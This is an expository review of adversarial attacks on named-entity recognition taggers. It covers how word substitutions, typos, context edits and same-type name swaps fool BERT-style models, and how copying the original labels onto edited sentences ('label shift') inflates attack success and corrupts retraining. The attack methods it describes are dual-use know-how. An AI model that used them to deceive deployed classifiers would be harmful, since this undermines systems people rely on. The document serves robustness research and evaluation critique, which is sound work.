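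A tagger with this bias would still tag Wilson as an organisation after "rackets" became "guidance", and this error would count as robustness in the attack score. If the tagger in the earlier calculation gave the new correct tag on only 40% of shifted candidates instead of 90%, the false share of successes would fall from 49% to 30%, but hidden errors would rise from 0.5% to 3% of all candidates. Attacks that edit only the context could never succeed against a tagger that ignored context altogether.

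Wang and colleagues recommend testing models both with edits that preserve the gold label and with edits that deliberately change it. On the second kind of test, the model passes only if it gives the new label. This would expose hidden errors, but someone has to supply the new label.

### What retraining on wrong tags teaches

A common defence is to add the successful adversarial examples to the training data and retrain the model. In the invented count, this would add 60 sentences, 18 of which have at least one wrong tag. The tagger was right on 12 of those 18, and retraining would push it towards the wrong answer on those. The five hidden errors would be added only if the researcher also included the failed attacks, and retraining would then reinforce them.

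The false successes may also affect retraining out of proportion to their number, because training pushes harder against a correct answer the more confident the tagger is in it. Taggers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the tag in the training data. Suppose a tagger gives "soccer" a 98% chance of being an ordinary word and a 1% chance of being a place. The loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, with the correct tag, but −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, with the carried-over tag.

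Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, studied image classification, where researchers also copy the original label onto the altered image. They prove that, under certain conditions, copying labels must make some of them wrong, and that the minimum share of wrong labels tends to grow with the size of the alteration and the ambiguity of the original data. If each altered image has only a 10% chance of needing a different label, copying the old labels is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of the set.

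They offer this as an explanation for robust overfitting, in which a model's error on attacked test images starts to rise again as adversarial training continues. In one experiment, they trained a model in the ordinary way on a set of adversarially altered images with their original labels, and the model overfitted. It did not overfit when they added random noise to the images instead, even when the noise was several times as strong. An adversarial change moves an image towards another class, which random noise doesn't do.

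Direct evidence of how wrong training tags affect NER comes from annotation errors rather than attacks. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained a tagger on the same 5,885 sentences with different sets of labels. Its F1 was 94.0 with clean labels and 89.8 with the original expert annotation, in which 5.5% of the labels were wrong. With a similar share of random errors (5.9%), F1 was still 93.7. The random errors followed no pattern, so the tagger could ignore them, at least early in training. But it learned the experts' mistakes from the start and repeated them when the same names appeared in the test set.

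Carried-over tags could act as random noise or as systematic errors. A single sentence with "soccer" tagged as a place looks like random noise, but the same bad swaps recur because attacks draw their replacements from fixed lists of similar words. A rule that tags every inserted word O also repeats its mistake whenever the word completes a name. If one attack generates all the new training data, its errors will probably be regular enough for the tagger to learn.

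More recent work suggests that the damage is local. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied taggers trained on labels written by large language models, now a common way to save on annotation. On OntoNotes, these taggers reached an F1 of 65.5, compared with 82.0 with clean labels. They sorted the wrong labels into missed names, invented names, wrong types and wrong boundaries. Label shift can produce all four: an inserted "Czech" with no tag is a missed name, "soccer" tagged as a place is an invented name, "Boeing" tagged as a location has the wrong type, and "York" tagged without "New" has the wrong boundary.

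On a version of CoNLL-2003, training that skipped only the wrongly labelled words restored F1 almost to the level of clean data. So there may be no need to discard a whole edited sentence because one or two of its tags have shifted. But it is difficult to know which tags have shifted. Without access to the correct tags, the same study's best methods raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset.

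Those methods flag words where the model's prediction differs from the label, and use the model's confidence to decide which of them to skip. This is reasonable for ordinary annotation, but adversarial examples are much harder to filter, because in every successful attack the tagger's output differs from the carried-over tags, whether the tagger is wrong or the tags are. A filter that dropped every mismatch would remove the wrong tags, but also the correct ones that retraining was meant to teach.

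Retraining can also appear to work when it has done harm. If the retrained tagger has learned to tag soccer as a place, and the researcher attacks it and scores it against carried-over tags again, its output will match them and the attack success rate will fall. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a related effect in image classification, where larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, which raises their scores on a test with the same errors. When Yang and colleagues retrained a tagger on attacked sentences, they also reported its F1 on the unedited test set. This is a useful check, but a tagger can do well on unedited sentences and still have learned the wrong tags for edited ones. To detect that, someone has to retag a sample of the edited sentences and score the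 tagger on it before and after retraining.

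## Keeping entities fixed and editing only the surrounding words

The most common safeguard against label shift is to leave the names in a sentence unchanged and edit only the words around them. Simoncini and Spanakis apply this rule in most of SeqAttack, their 2021 library of attacks on taggers, and several other studies use a version of it. The rule prevents the crudest label shifts, such as those caused by replacing "Sydney" with "soccer", but the correct tag for a name also depends on the surrounding words, which these attacks still change.

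### How SeqAttack scores an edit

SeqAttack needed a new goal function because a tagger gives an answer for every word rather than one for the whole sentence. The function scores each word against its gold tag in the original sentence:

- A context word scores 0, whatever the tagger predicts for it.
- A word in a name scores 1 − p if the tagger still gives it the original tag, where p is the tagger's confidence in that tag.
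- A word in a name scores 1 if the tagger gives it any other tag.

The attack tries to raise the tagger's average probability of a wrong tag across the words in names. The sentence about Jane Villanueva has six such words. If the tagger is 95% confident in the correct tag for each, the sentence scores 0.05. An edit that makes the tagger miss only "Chicago" raises the score to (1 + 5 × 0.05)/6, or about 0.21, and counts as a success because one wrong name is enough.

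Because context words always score 0, the attack ignores any new names that the tagger predicts. Simoncini and Spanakis give as their reason that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only the gold entities. That is true of recall, but precision falls when a tagger predicts a name that isn't there. The scoring is useful when an attack inserts "Czech" with the tag O and the tagger correctly labels it MISC, since this doesn't count as a success. However, the attack also misses real errors in which the tagger labels an ordinary word as a name.

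The main test ignores flips between B and I tags of the same type, so a tagger doesn't count as fooled if it changes "York" from B-LOC to I-LOC after an attack inserts "New" before the word. But if the attack inserts "University" after "York", the name becomes an organisation's, and a tagger that correctly tags "York" as B-ORG is counted as fooled.

Other scoring rules offer less protection. When Yang and colleagues adapted CLARE to NER and counted any changed tag as a success, it succeeded on 41% to 56% of sentences, compared with 37% in SeqAttack. The datasets and taggers also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the gap. TextAttack now has its own NER goal function, which adds up the tagger's confidence in every entity of a chosen type, such as persons, and rewards edits that lower the total. It doesn't use the gold tags, so an edit that removes a person's name from the sentence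 counts as progress.

### Six attacks on 256 sentences

SeqAttack's rules for names vary with the attack. BERT-Attack and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the context. The original CLARE, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can replace a word, insert one or merge neighbouring words, but SeqAttack's version doesn't merge. DeepWordBug makes typos, and SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence.

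Simoncini and Spanakis ran the attacks on a BERT tagger trained on CoNLL-2003. They chose 256 test sentences in which the tagger got at most 10% of the names wrong, so it got every name right in sentences with fewer than ten. Each attack had up to 120 seconds and 512 queries per sentence. The tagger's F1 on the unedited sentences was 98%.

| Attack | Rules for names | Success rate | F1 after attack |
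|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Names frozen; replacements that are names rejected | 44% | 79% |
| CLARE | As above; inserted words tagged O; B and I tags repaired if a name is split | 37% | 79% |
| SCPN | At least one name must survive; all other words tagged O | 18% | 91% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | Names may be edited | 78% | 49% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | Names frozen | 27% | 89% |
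| DeepWordBug, up to 30 character edits | Names frozen | 30% | 87% |

With 256 sentences, the sampling error on these rates is up to about six percentage points either way, so the difference between BERT-Attack and CLARE is uncertain.

Some of the successful attacks clearly cause real tagging errors. In one, changing "standings" to "ranking" made the tagger stop recognising "Super G", a skiing event, as a name. The two words mean nearly the same thing, and no annotator would drop the tag. But the study uses only automatic measures, so we can't tell how much of the 44% comes from errors like this one.

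Inserting a word next to an entity can change the correct tags even when the entity's own words stay the same. *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, by Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, prints ten of CLARE's attempts on a sentence that starts "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title". Each one inserts something after "Japan", such as "ain", "ama" or "A". None of them fooled the tagger. Most are gibberish and don't change the correct tags, but "Japan A" could be the name of a reserve team, in which case "A" is part of the name and the O tag it automatically gets is wrong. A filter that looks for names would probably not catch the letter A.

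### Typos inside and outside names

The largest gap in the table is between two versions of the same typo attack, which succeeded on 78% of sentences when it could edit names and on 27% when it couldn't. Raising the limit to 30 edits brought the second version to only 30%, so the low limit does not explain its lower success rate.

This comparison shows that access to names matters, because the tagger, the sentences and the type of edit are otherwise the same. The effect is large given that names make up only about 17% of the words in CoNLL-2003 (Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*).

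An attack that edits names can succeed without making the tagger err more often, because the edits may change the correct tags. If a typo turns "Chicago" into "Chciago", an annotator would still see a place, and a tagger that misses it is wrong. If "Paris" becomes "Pairs", the tagger may be right to find no name. Simoncini and Spanakis say that their attack's success is most likely due to its ability to modify names, which would be true whether the edits caused tagging errors or changed the correct tags.

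The 51-point difference doesn't measure how many successes involved an edited name, because an attack that may edit names can do so even in sentences where editing only the context would have worked. It succeeded on about 200 sentences, and it might have edited a name in nearly all of them. The frozen version can also cause label shift, since a typo in a context word can produce a different word. To separate real errors from false ones, annotators would have to tag the 200 edited sentences without seeing the originals, which is a small job.

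A later experiment provides some evidence of real errors. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues found that a standard method of ranking words by importance picked context words 98.9% of the time on CoNLL-2003. When they adjusted the method to choose more names, the success rate of an attack that changes one word rose from 25% to 36%. They replaced names only with others from the same category, so this gain is harder to attribute to label shift. Their attack also succeeded 25.6% of the time on Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, compared with 18.2% for replacing a random word.

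### Retraining on the attacked sentences

Simoncini and Spanakis also tested whether retraining on adversarial examples protects a tagger. They trained a weaker tagger on 5,000 sentences, attacked those sentences, added some of the resulting examples to the training data and trained the tagger again from scratch.

| Attack | Examples added | Success rate | F1 under attack | F1 on unedited test set |
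|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, names editable | None | 89% | 51% | 90% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 500 | 84% | 72% | 90% |
| DeepWordBug, names editable | 2,000 | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| BERT-Attack | None | 20% | 89% | 90% |
| BERT-Attack | 500 | 16% | 94% | 91% |
| BERT-Attack | 1,000 | 12% | 94% | 91% |

Retraining on typos raised F1 under attack by 28 points but lowered the attack's success rate by only seven. The two measures can change by different amounts because an attack counts as successful if the tagger gets even one name in the sentence wrong. The retrained tagger still got at least one name wrong in most sentences, but successful attacks caused errors in 67% of the names in a sentence on average, down from 78%.

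BERT-Attack's starting success rate of 20% is oddly low compared with the 44% it achieved against the stronger tagger. The most likely reason is that it had 60 seconds per sentence here instead of 120, since success rates depend partly on how long the attack may search.

The gains on unedited text are small but reassuring, since they come with no visible drawback. The gains under attack are harder to interpret, because some may come from learning wrong tags carried over from the original sentences. BERT-Attack's examples should contain fewer of these tags because it doesn't edit names. Simoncini and Spanakis recommend word-level attacks over typos for retraining for a different reason, that their typo-ridden sentences are unlikely to occur in practice.

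### Attacking the context of one name at a time

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij take more care over the choice of replacement words. They adapt TextFooler to attack each name in a sentence separately, because a tagger may rely on different context words for different names. While attacking one name, the search leaves all the others unchanged. It is otherwise much like TextFooler's, with the same ranking by deletion and part-of-speech filter. A synonym must have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the word it replaces, and the edited sentence must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The attack stops only when every word in the name has a wrong tag or there are no context words left to try.

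The importance of a word w for a tag Y that survives its deletion is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the raw score for Y and X is the sentence. If the deletion changes the predicted tag to Z, the attack adds F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X), the rise in the score of the wrong tag. For a name of several words, it sums the results.

The limit of 0.5 on word similarity is stricter than in earlier work. It admits "obtained" for "bought" and "puss" for "cat", but excludes "forfeited" and "dustpan", though both are among the 50 nearest words. The limit of 0.8 on sentence similarity is looser than it sounds. In the earlier toy model, it would let an attack replace one word in five with an unrelated word.

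On CoNLL-2003, the attack made a BERT tagger completely mislabel 36.3% of the names it had previously tagged correctly. It partly mislabelled another 51.0%, meaning that at least half of the words in the name were wrong, but not all. A one-word name can't be partly wrong under this definition, so more than half of all the names counted must have had multiple words. That share is surprisingly high for news text, and the count may include the fragments into which BERT splits rare words, so the figure for complete errors is safer to use.

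In 47.4% of those complete errors the tagger missed the name, and in 52.6% it chose the wrong type. That is about 17% and 19% of all the names attacked. Changing the context can change a name's correct type, for example from company to person, but it seldom stops the name from being a name, so most of the missed names are probably real errors rather than label shift. Results on one medical dataset support this. Its only entity type is disease, so no edit could change one type into another, but the attack still made the tagger miss 20.2% of the names completely.

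The 19% with a changed type are more doubtful. The most damaging edits were within one or two words of the name and often replaced a verb. An annotator unsure whether "Indianapolis" means the city or the team would look at those same words. A single replacement fooled the tagger in more than three quarters of cases, which limits how much the sentence can have changed, but replacing one verb may be enough to change the correct type.

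Without word ranking, complete errors fell from 37.3% to 9.5% in a separate run on CoNLL-2003. The unranked version also changed only half as many words, so the choice of words may not explain the whole drop.

The filters let some poor synonyms through. For "surfed" in "surfed the Internet", the 50 nearest words included "paddled". "Vie" in "vie for top UN post" became "existence", because "vie" is French for "life". The part-of-speech filter missed changes from "open" to "openness" and from "influence" to "implication". Such edits make bad English, but they rarely change which words are names. They would cause more trouble in an attack on a part-of-speech tagger, because "openness" needs a noun tag wherever "open" was a verb or an adjective. The study's human judges rated the grammar of the edited sentences but did not retag them.

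Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, adapted the method to two Polish taggers whose confidence scores are not available. He masked each context word in turn and ranked the words by how many predicted names changed. With one context word replaced at a time, F1 fell by only one to four points. This is consistent with the much higher figures from 2021, because Walkowiak averaged over five edited versions per name and included context words in the F1 score, whereas Dirkson and colleagues searched for an edit that worked and counted only names. He scored the results against the original tags too.

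### Synonyms or a language model's suggestions

Chen and colleagues separated two decisions that most attacks combine: which context words to change, and what to replace them with. They compared five ways of choosing the words:

- at random
- by part of speech, taking only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- by grammar, taking words linked to a name in the sentence's parse
- by position, taking words in noun phrases close to a name
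- by gradient, taking the words that interact most strongly with the name inside a BERT model

They then replaced each chosen word with either a random synonym from the dictionary database WordNet or a word that the language model RoBERTa predicted for the blank. The attacks targeted a BERT tagger.

Changing five words lowered F1 by about 10 to 20%. Selecting the words by gradient or at random lowered it most, while selecting them by part of speech lowered it least in most cases. The success of random selection casts some doubt on the idea that an attack should look for informative words, although random selection also lowered sentence similarity more. Five changes may be too many for the selection method to matter much, since they affect nearly a quarter of the context words in an average OntoNotes sentence.

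RoBERTa's suggestions did much more damage than synonyms, though they left the sentences slightly less similar to the originals. One explanation is that they expose more real errors. A synonym keeps the clue that the original word gave, so the tagger's task hardly changes. A language model can write a context that is fluent but unlike anything in the training data, and a tagger that had learned only the usual phrases would fail on it.

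The other explanation is more label shift. RoBERTa fills a blank without access to the original word, so if that word was "rackets", the replacement may not keep "Wilson" a brand. RoBERTa can also fill the blank with a name, and Chen and colleagues describe no filter to prevent this. Since they measure F1 rather than SeqAttack's score, a tagger that correctly found the new name would lose precision.

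Both explanations are probably partly right, and the experiment can't separate them. Annotators could test this by retagging the sentences edited by each method. If the extra damage from RoBERTa disappeared when the tagger was scored against the new tags, label shift was the cause. Synonyms would need the same check, because a dictionary lists every sense of a word and the attack picks one at random, so it could replace a sports "racket" with "din" or "swindle".

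The results of this experiment are more trustworthy than a success rate because Chen and colleagues don't test replacements on the victim model and keep whichever one fools it, so the search can't pick out sentences whose labels have shifted. The same is true of Srinivasan and Vajjala, who let a language model refill up to three random context words per sentence. On CoNLL-2003, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.84 for one tagger and from 0.92 to 0.85 for two others. Label shift may account for some of those seven points, but its share of the drop should be close to its share among edits in general.

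Results differ on W-NUT 2017, a dataset of social media posts. Chen and colleagues found their attacks less effective there, and suggest that taggers can't rely heavily on context when the text is so noisy. Srinivasan and Vajjala saw F1 fall by only two points, from 0.60 to 0.58. But Dirkson and colleagues completely fooled their tagger on 42.2% of names, more than on CoNLL-2003. This is probably because they measured success differently. They attacked only names that the tagger had got right, and kept searching until an edit worked. F1 covers all names, including those the tagger already had wrong, which a random edit might correct.

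### What freezing the names leaves open

Keeping entities fixed can fail in two ways. A fixed name can still change type, as "Wilson" did, or become part of a longer name, as "York" did. Better synonyms prevent only some of the type changes.

The second gap is in the filter that rejects names as replacements. To recognise a name, an attack needs a list of names or another tagger. Matching against a list ignores context, and a tagger makes mistakes. With ordinary words that are also names, such as "mark" and "may", the filter will sometimes reject the ordinary word and sometimes accept the name. If the filter is similar to the victim, it is likely to let through the names that the victim misses.

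In SeqAttack, a new name that an edit introduces undetected does little direct harm to the score, because the goal function ignores new names. But it causes harm if it changes the type or boundary of a frozen name next to it, or if the example is used for retraining, where the new name is wrongly tagged O.

Even a safeguard that removes half of the edits that change the correct tags lowers the share of false successes by less than half. In the earlier calculation, these edits made up 5% of candidates but 49% of successes. If freezing and filtering remove half of them and leave everything else unchanged, false successes fall to 32% of all successes, because the search still looks for the ones that remain.

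Filters based on meaning can also reject valid examples. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues change "against" to "for" in "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United", and the tagger then labels Ronaldo as an organisation. They call this example improper because the meaning has changed. But Ronaldo is still a person and Manchester United is still a club, so the correct tags are the same and the tagger has made a real error.

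### Names in a context that calls for another type

Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, assume that a name's context should determine its type. They tested four NER systems on five English datasets, and two of their attacks put names in contexts where they don't belong.

The first attack replaces each name with one of a different type, such as "Alice" with "London". F1 fell sharply for every system. Das and Paik explain that the systems had learned "London" as a location and kept tagging it as one regardless of context. This explanation makes sense only if the expected tag is still that of the original name, so the attack relies on carried-over tags even though it deliberately changes the type of each name.

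Whether those tags are right depends on the sentence. In "London married her second husband in May", London is clearly a person, and a tagger that labels it a location is relying on the name alone. In "London rejected the offer", London could be a person, a government or a company, and under many guidelines an annotator would keep the location tag. Das and Paik count the location tag as an error in both cases. They present their method's lack of human intervention as an advantage, but only a human could tell these two cases apart.

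Their second attack moves randomly chosen names to random places in the text, which usually makes it ungrammatical. Each name keeps its usual tag, but unlike in the first attack, they want the system to get that tag wrong, because a system that uses context should do worse when the context is meaningless. Performance fell for every system, though generally by less than under the first attack. It fell most for Flair, which Das and Paik count in Flair's favour. Flair had also coped best with the first attack.

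Reversing the score allows for edits that make the old tags wrong, but it doesn't supply new ones. A person would probably still read "Alice" in a garbled sentence as someone's name, in which case a system that tags it as a name is right. If the correct tag has changed, a system should get credit for finding the new one, but this test equally rewards any tag that differs from the old one. A tagger that labelled every word in ungrammatical text O would get the best possible result.

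## Replacing a name with another name of the same type

Das and Paik changed each name's type on purpose. A more common attack keeps the type, so that a city replaces a city and a person replaces a person, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. This is a useful test because taggers constantly have to label names that weren't in their training data. Keeping the type also gives a reason to trust the original tags, since a sentence that needs a place tag for "Beijing" should need one for "Bari" too. But the new name has to have that type in this particular sentence, and choosing it from a list of places doesn't guarantee that.

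### Rebuilding the tags

The new name often has a different number of words from the old one, so the attack can't copy the tags by position. Suppose the sentence is "The mayor of Beijing resigned." and the attack replaces "Beijing" with "Rio de Janeiro":

| | The | mayor | of | Rio | de | Janeiro | resigned | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags, copied by position | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | (none) | (none) |
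| Rebuilt tags | O | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC | O | O |

If the old name has m words and the new one has k, the attack replaces the m old tags with one B tag followed by k − 1 I tags, all of the old name's type. The tags after the name are unchanged but shift by k − m places, which is two in this example.

The scoring also has to allow for the new length. If any change in the tagger's output counted as a success, replacing a one-word place name with "Rio de Janeiro" would count as a successful attack even if the tagger labelled the new name perfectly, because the output would go from one location tag to three.

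### How RockNER finds new names

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, built a large test of this kind from OntoNotes. Their new names come from Wikidata, a free database in which every person, place or thing has its own entry. For each name in the test set, the method works as follows:

1. A program links the name to its Wikidata entry, for instance "Beijing" to the entry for the Chinese capital.
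2. A query reads the entry's class from its "instance of" field. For Beijing this is "big city".
3. Another query collects other members of the class, such as "Bari".

Lin and colleagues then checked the classes by hand and removed names that the program had linked to the wrong entry. For people, they randomly combined first, middle and last names from Wikidata's lists.

The classes are much finer than the dataset's ten types. There are 1,090 classes, 237 of them for geopolitical entities (GPE), so the attack replaces the name of a big city with that of another big city rather than a country. The 7,433 names in the test set had 279,290 candidate replacements in total. The attack replaced 93% of the names, each with a randomly chosen candidate. The training data contained 68% of the distinct words in the original names but only 31% of those in the new ones.

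RockNER's second level edits the context. It masks up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and fills each gap with a word that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, so that the result is unusual but still grammatical. It creates several versions of each sentence this way and picks one that makes the weakest tagger do worse.

Lin and colleagues tested six taggers, including these four:

| Tagger | F1, original | Names swapped | Context changed | Both |
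|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF (no pretraining) | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy (a software library) | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

(CRF stands for conditional random field, a final layer that scores whole sequences of tags rather than one tag at a time.)

Swapping names lowered RoBERTa-CRF's score by 29 points, and changing the context lowered it by five. Doing both lowered it by 34, almost exactly the sum, which suggests that the two attacks expose different weaknesses. The small overlap in errors also supports this, since only 4% of the names mistagged under either attack were mistagged under both.

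Many of the errors are clearly real mistakes by the tagger. When "Beijing Tiyu Guangbo" replaced "Beijing Traffic Radio Station" in a sentence about one of the station's hosts, RoBERTa-CRF labelled the new name as a person. Other swaps make the sentence ungrammatical. One changed "in comparison to China" to "in comparison to Danish Realm", which needs "the" before "Danish", and the tagger labelled only "Danish", as a nationality.

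Confusion between types rose most for natural locations, such as mountains and rivers. The share of these that the tagger labelled as GPE rose by 30 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar place names. Another possible cause is that Wikidata's classes don't match OntoNotes types. A class such as "region" could contain both natural areas and areas with a government, and swapping one for the other would change the correct tag. The manual check should have removed the worst of these classes, but nobody has measured how many remain.

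### Names that taggers misread on their own

Lin and colleagues describe one more filter in a footnote. They gave the taggers each candidate name as a sentence by itself and kept only the names that the taggers got wrong. This was meant to ensure that the new names were unlike the training data.

The filter does find hard names, but a tagger can misread a name shown without context either because it has never seen the name or because the name is ambiguous. "Markham", which replaced "Beijing Municipality" in one sentence, is both a Canadian city and a surname, and nobody could tell which is meant from the name alone.

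Suppose 10% of the names in a class are ambiguous, and the taggers mislabel 60% of those and 20% of the rest. If the filter keeps only mislabelled names, ambiguous names make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%, of the resulting list. Their share rises whenever taggers mislabel ambiguous names more often than others.

An ambiguous name is a fair test if the sentence makes its type clear. The tagger found no name in "departments from Markham", which is wrong whether Markham is a city or a person. But in a sentence like "Beijing rejected the offer", only the name shows that the subject is a place. If "Markham" replaces "Beijing", the sentence no longer shows this, but the carried-over tag is still GPE. Tagging "Markham" as a person would then be reasonable, and many annotators would do the same.

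The filter also makes scores such as the F1 of 63.4 too pessimistic as estimates for new names in general, because Lin and colleagues selected the names for being hard.

It also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that taggers memorise names instead of reasoning from context. After the names were swapped, RoBERTa-CRF still labelled 62.6% of the new names exactly right. People's names came from a separate process and may not have been filtered. But even if the tagger got all of those right, it must also have got nearly half of the others right. If it had mislabelled those names in isolation, the surrounding sentence must have helped.

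### Fifty attempts at each name

The entity attack in *Breaking BERT* replaces a name with another that has the same type label in the dataset. It draws 50 of these names at random and discards any that push the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. If the tagger mislabels any of the remaining names, the attack succeeds and outputs the one with the highest similarity.

The attack succeeded on 97.5% of the names that BERT had tagged correctly in CoNLL-2003, 89.5% in W-NUT 2017 and over 99% in two medical datasets. Dirkson and colleagues conclude that BERT taggers can't identify names from context alone.

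That conclusion is too strong, because the attack needs only one error in 50 attempts. If a tagger mislabelled each random replacement with a probability of 7%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. A tagger that labels the great majority of new names correctly could therefore still produce this result. The true error rate per replacement is probably higher than 7%, since some names' tags are harder to change than others and the similarity filter removes some candidates, but the success rate isn't enough to calculate it.

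Trying fifty candidates per name also magnifies the effect of label shift. If only 2% of candidates changed the correct tag, a perfect tagger would still count as fooled on 64% of names.

Dirkson and colleagues point out some odd replacements, such as one where the village of Tavildara in Tajikistan replaces "U.S.". This can make a sentence absurd, but the correct tag stays the same because CoNLL-2003 uses LOC for both countries and villages. Dirkson and colleagues also accept false sentences. "Tokyo is the capital of China" is false, but a tagger should still label "China" as a place.

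Their example of a good replacement is more worrying. The attack changed "Washington administration" to "Clinton administration", and they cite this as a case where the new name is close in meaning to the old one. CoNLL-2003 contains news reports from 1996, in which "Washington" here most naturally means the seat of government and should be tagged LOC. "Clinton" is a person, so if the attack kept a LOC tag, a tagger that predicted PER was right. The example doesn't include the tags, and the swap may have been harmless if the annotators had tagged this "Washington" as a person.

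More generally, a list of names by type records each name's type without the context that justified it. In a sports report, "Chicago" can be the name of a team, so it is added to the list of organisations. The attack may then use it to replace "Boeing" in "Boeing opened a factory in Wichita". In the new sentence, "Chicago" is a city, so the correct tag has changed even though the attack followed its rule of replacing a name with another of the same type.

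This may help to explain why 79% of the successful attacks on CoNLL-2003 made the tagger choose the wrong type, while only 21% made it miss the name. On the medical dataset whose only type is disease, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of names, and most of those successes are probably real errors. (Abbreviations are a possible exception, because a disease's initials may mean nothing in another sentence.)

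Some attacks succeed without introducing an unfamiliar name. Replacing "New York" with "NEW YORK" caused some of the taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 to make errors, although an annotator would give both the same tag.

### Choosing which names to replace

While RockNER replaces nearly every name, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues replace only the words that most affect the tagger's output. They find these words with integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the output at each step. To stop the method from picking mostly context words, they first train a network to rewrite the names' vectors so that a second network can't recover the context words from them.

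For each selected name, the attack looks up its category in Wikidata and draws up to ten other names from that category. "Manchester United", for example, is an association football club, so the candidates include FC Barcelona and Arsenal. The attack then ranks the results by a sentence similarity score.

On OntoNotes, replacing up to three important words in names lowered BERT-CRF's F1 from 90.3 to 51.1, compared with 59.2 for RockNER's swaps. Choosing words by importance probably explains part of the difference, since choosing them at random lowered the attack's success rate by 10% on this dataset. Jin and colleagues also let the attack try up to ten versions of a sentence, while RockNER makes one random draw per name.

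Their published examples are not all convincing. In one, the attack changes only "the" to "my" in "the China News program will end here", and the tagger's label for "China News" switches from organisation to work of art. They count this as an error, but a television programme is arguably a work of art, and if so, the second label is the better one.

In another example, "Berlin Municipality" replaces "Beijing Municipality", and the tagger labels it an organisation instead of a geopolitical entity (GPE). The phrases are so similar that the correct tag should stay the same, so this looks like a real error, though a mild one.

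### The charge of label shift

In a 2023 preprint, Yang and colleagues name RockNER and *Breaking BERT* as rare examples of attacks designed for NER and say that both cause label shift, but they don't count how often it happens in either. They illustrate the problem with edits involving "soccer" and the World Trade Organization, which they attribute to an attacker from the TextAttack library. Neither paper's name-swapping method could replace "Sydney" with "soccer", because both require another name of the same type.

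Label shift is most plausible in RockNER's context edits. These edits use words to which BERT assigns a low probability, and RockNER doesn't check that the words preserve a name's type. It also favours versions that make a tagger do worse, which makes label shift more likely. But the context edits lower RoBERTa-CRF's F1 by only five points, so they can't account for most of RockNER's effect.

RockNER's name swaps are much better protected against label shift because they match fine-grained classes that people have checked, and they don't search for a replacement that fools the tagger in the particular sentence. Ambiguous names are still a risk, and the filter increases it. *Breaking BERT* matches only the dataset's broad types and allows 50 attempts, so label shift is more likely to affect its 97.5% than RockNER's scores. Its similarity threshold does little to help.

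An attack could also require the replacement name to suit the sentence, but this leaves fewer names to choose from. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a study of taggers that detect private information, notes that in the extreme case, where the replacement must fully match its sentence and annotations, only the original name is left.

The same study tried swaps as training data, replacing organisation names with others of the same language and type with a probability of 25% or 50%, and found no benefit. Lin and colleagues had found a small benefit in 2021. In their tests, training on names moved from other sentences raised RoBERTa-CRF's F1 on swapped names from 63.4 to 64.7, but lowered it on the original test set from 92.4 to 91.4. Replacing the letters of names with random ones raised both scores, to 66.3 on swapped names and 92.6 on the original test set. A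 nonsense name can't belong to the wrong type, so the tagger has to learn from the context.

### Inflected names

In English, a new name usually fits into the old one's place unchanged, but Polish names take different endings depending on their role in the sentence. "In Kraków" is "w Krakowie", and "to Warsaw" is "do Warszawy". An attack that replaces "Krakowie" with "Warszawy" produces the ungrammatical "w Warszawy" instead of "w Warszawie".

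Walkowiak also ran the entity attack on his two Polish taggers: Liner2, which uses hand-designed features, and WiNER, which uses a Polish version of RoBERTa. He replaced one name at a time with names of the same class from other texts in the dataset, using at most five replacements for each name. The match was fairly close because there were 62 classes, compared with CoNLL-2003's four types.

| Dataset | Tagger | F1 before | F1 after |
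|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr (mixed genres) | Liner2 | 86 | 76 |
| KPWr (mixed genres) | WiNER | 89 | 71 |
| CEN (economic news) | Liner2 | 88 | 76 |
| CEN (economic news) | WiNER | 92 | 75 |

Walkowiak labels parts of speech before the attack but describes no step that inflects the new name, so the name probably has the wrong ending in some of the edited sentences. This rarely causes label shift in NER, because "Warszawy" still names a city even where the sentence needs a different ending. However, some errors then occur on sentences no Polish speaker would write. For a part-of-speech tagger whose tags record grammatical case, a wrong ending could also change the correct tag.

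Bad inflection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Liner2 takes grammatical features as input, so wrong endings should hurt it more than WiNER, yet its performance fell less on both datasets. This is weak evidence, since Liner2 already missed many more names before the attack.

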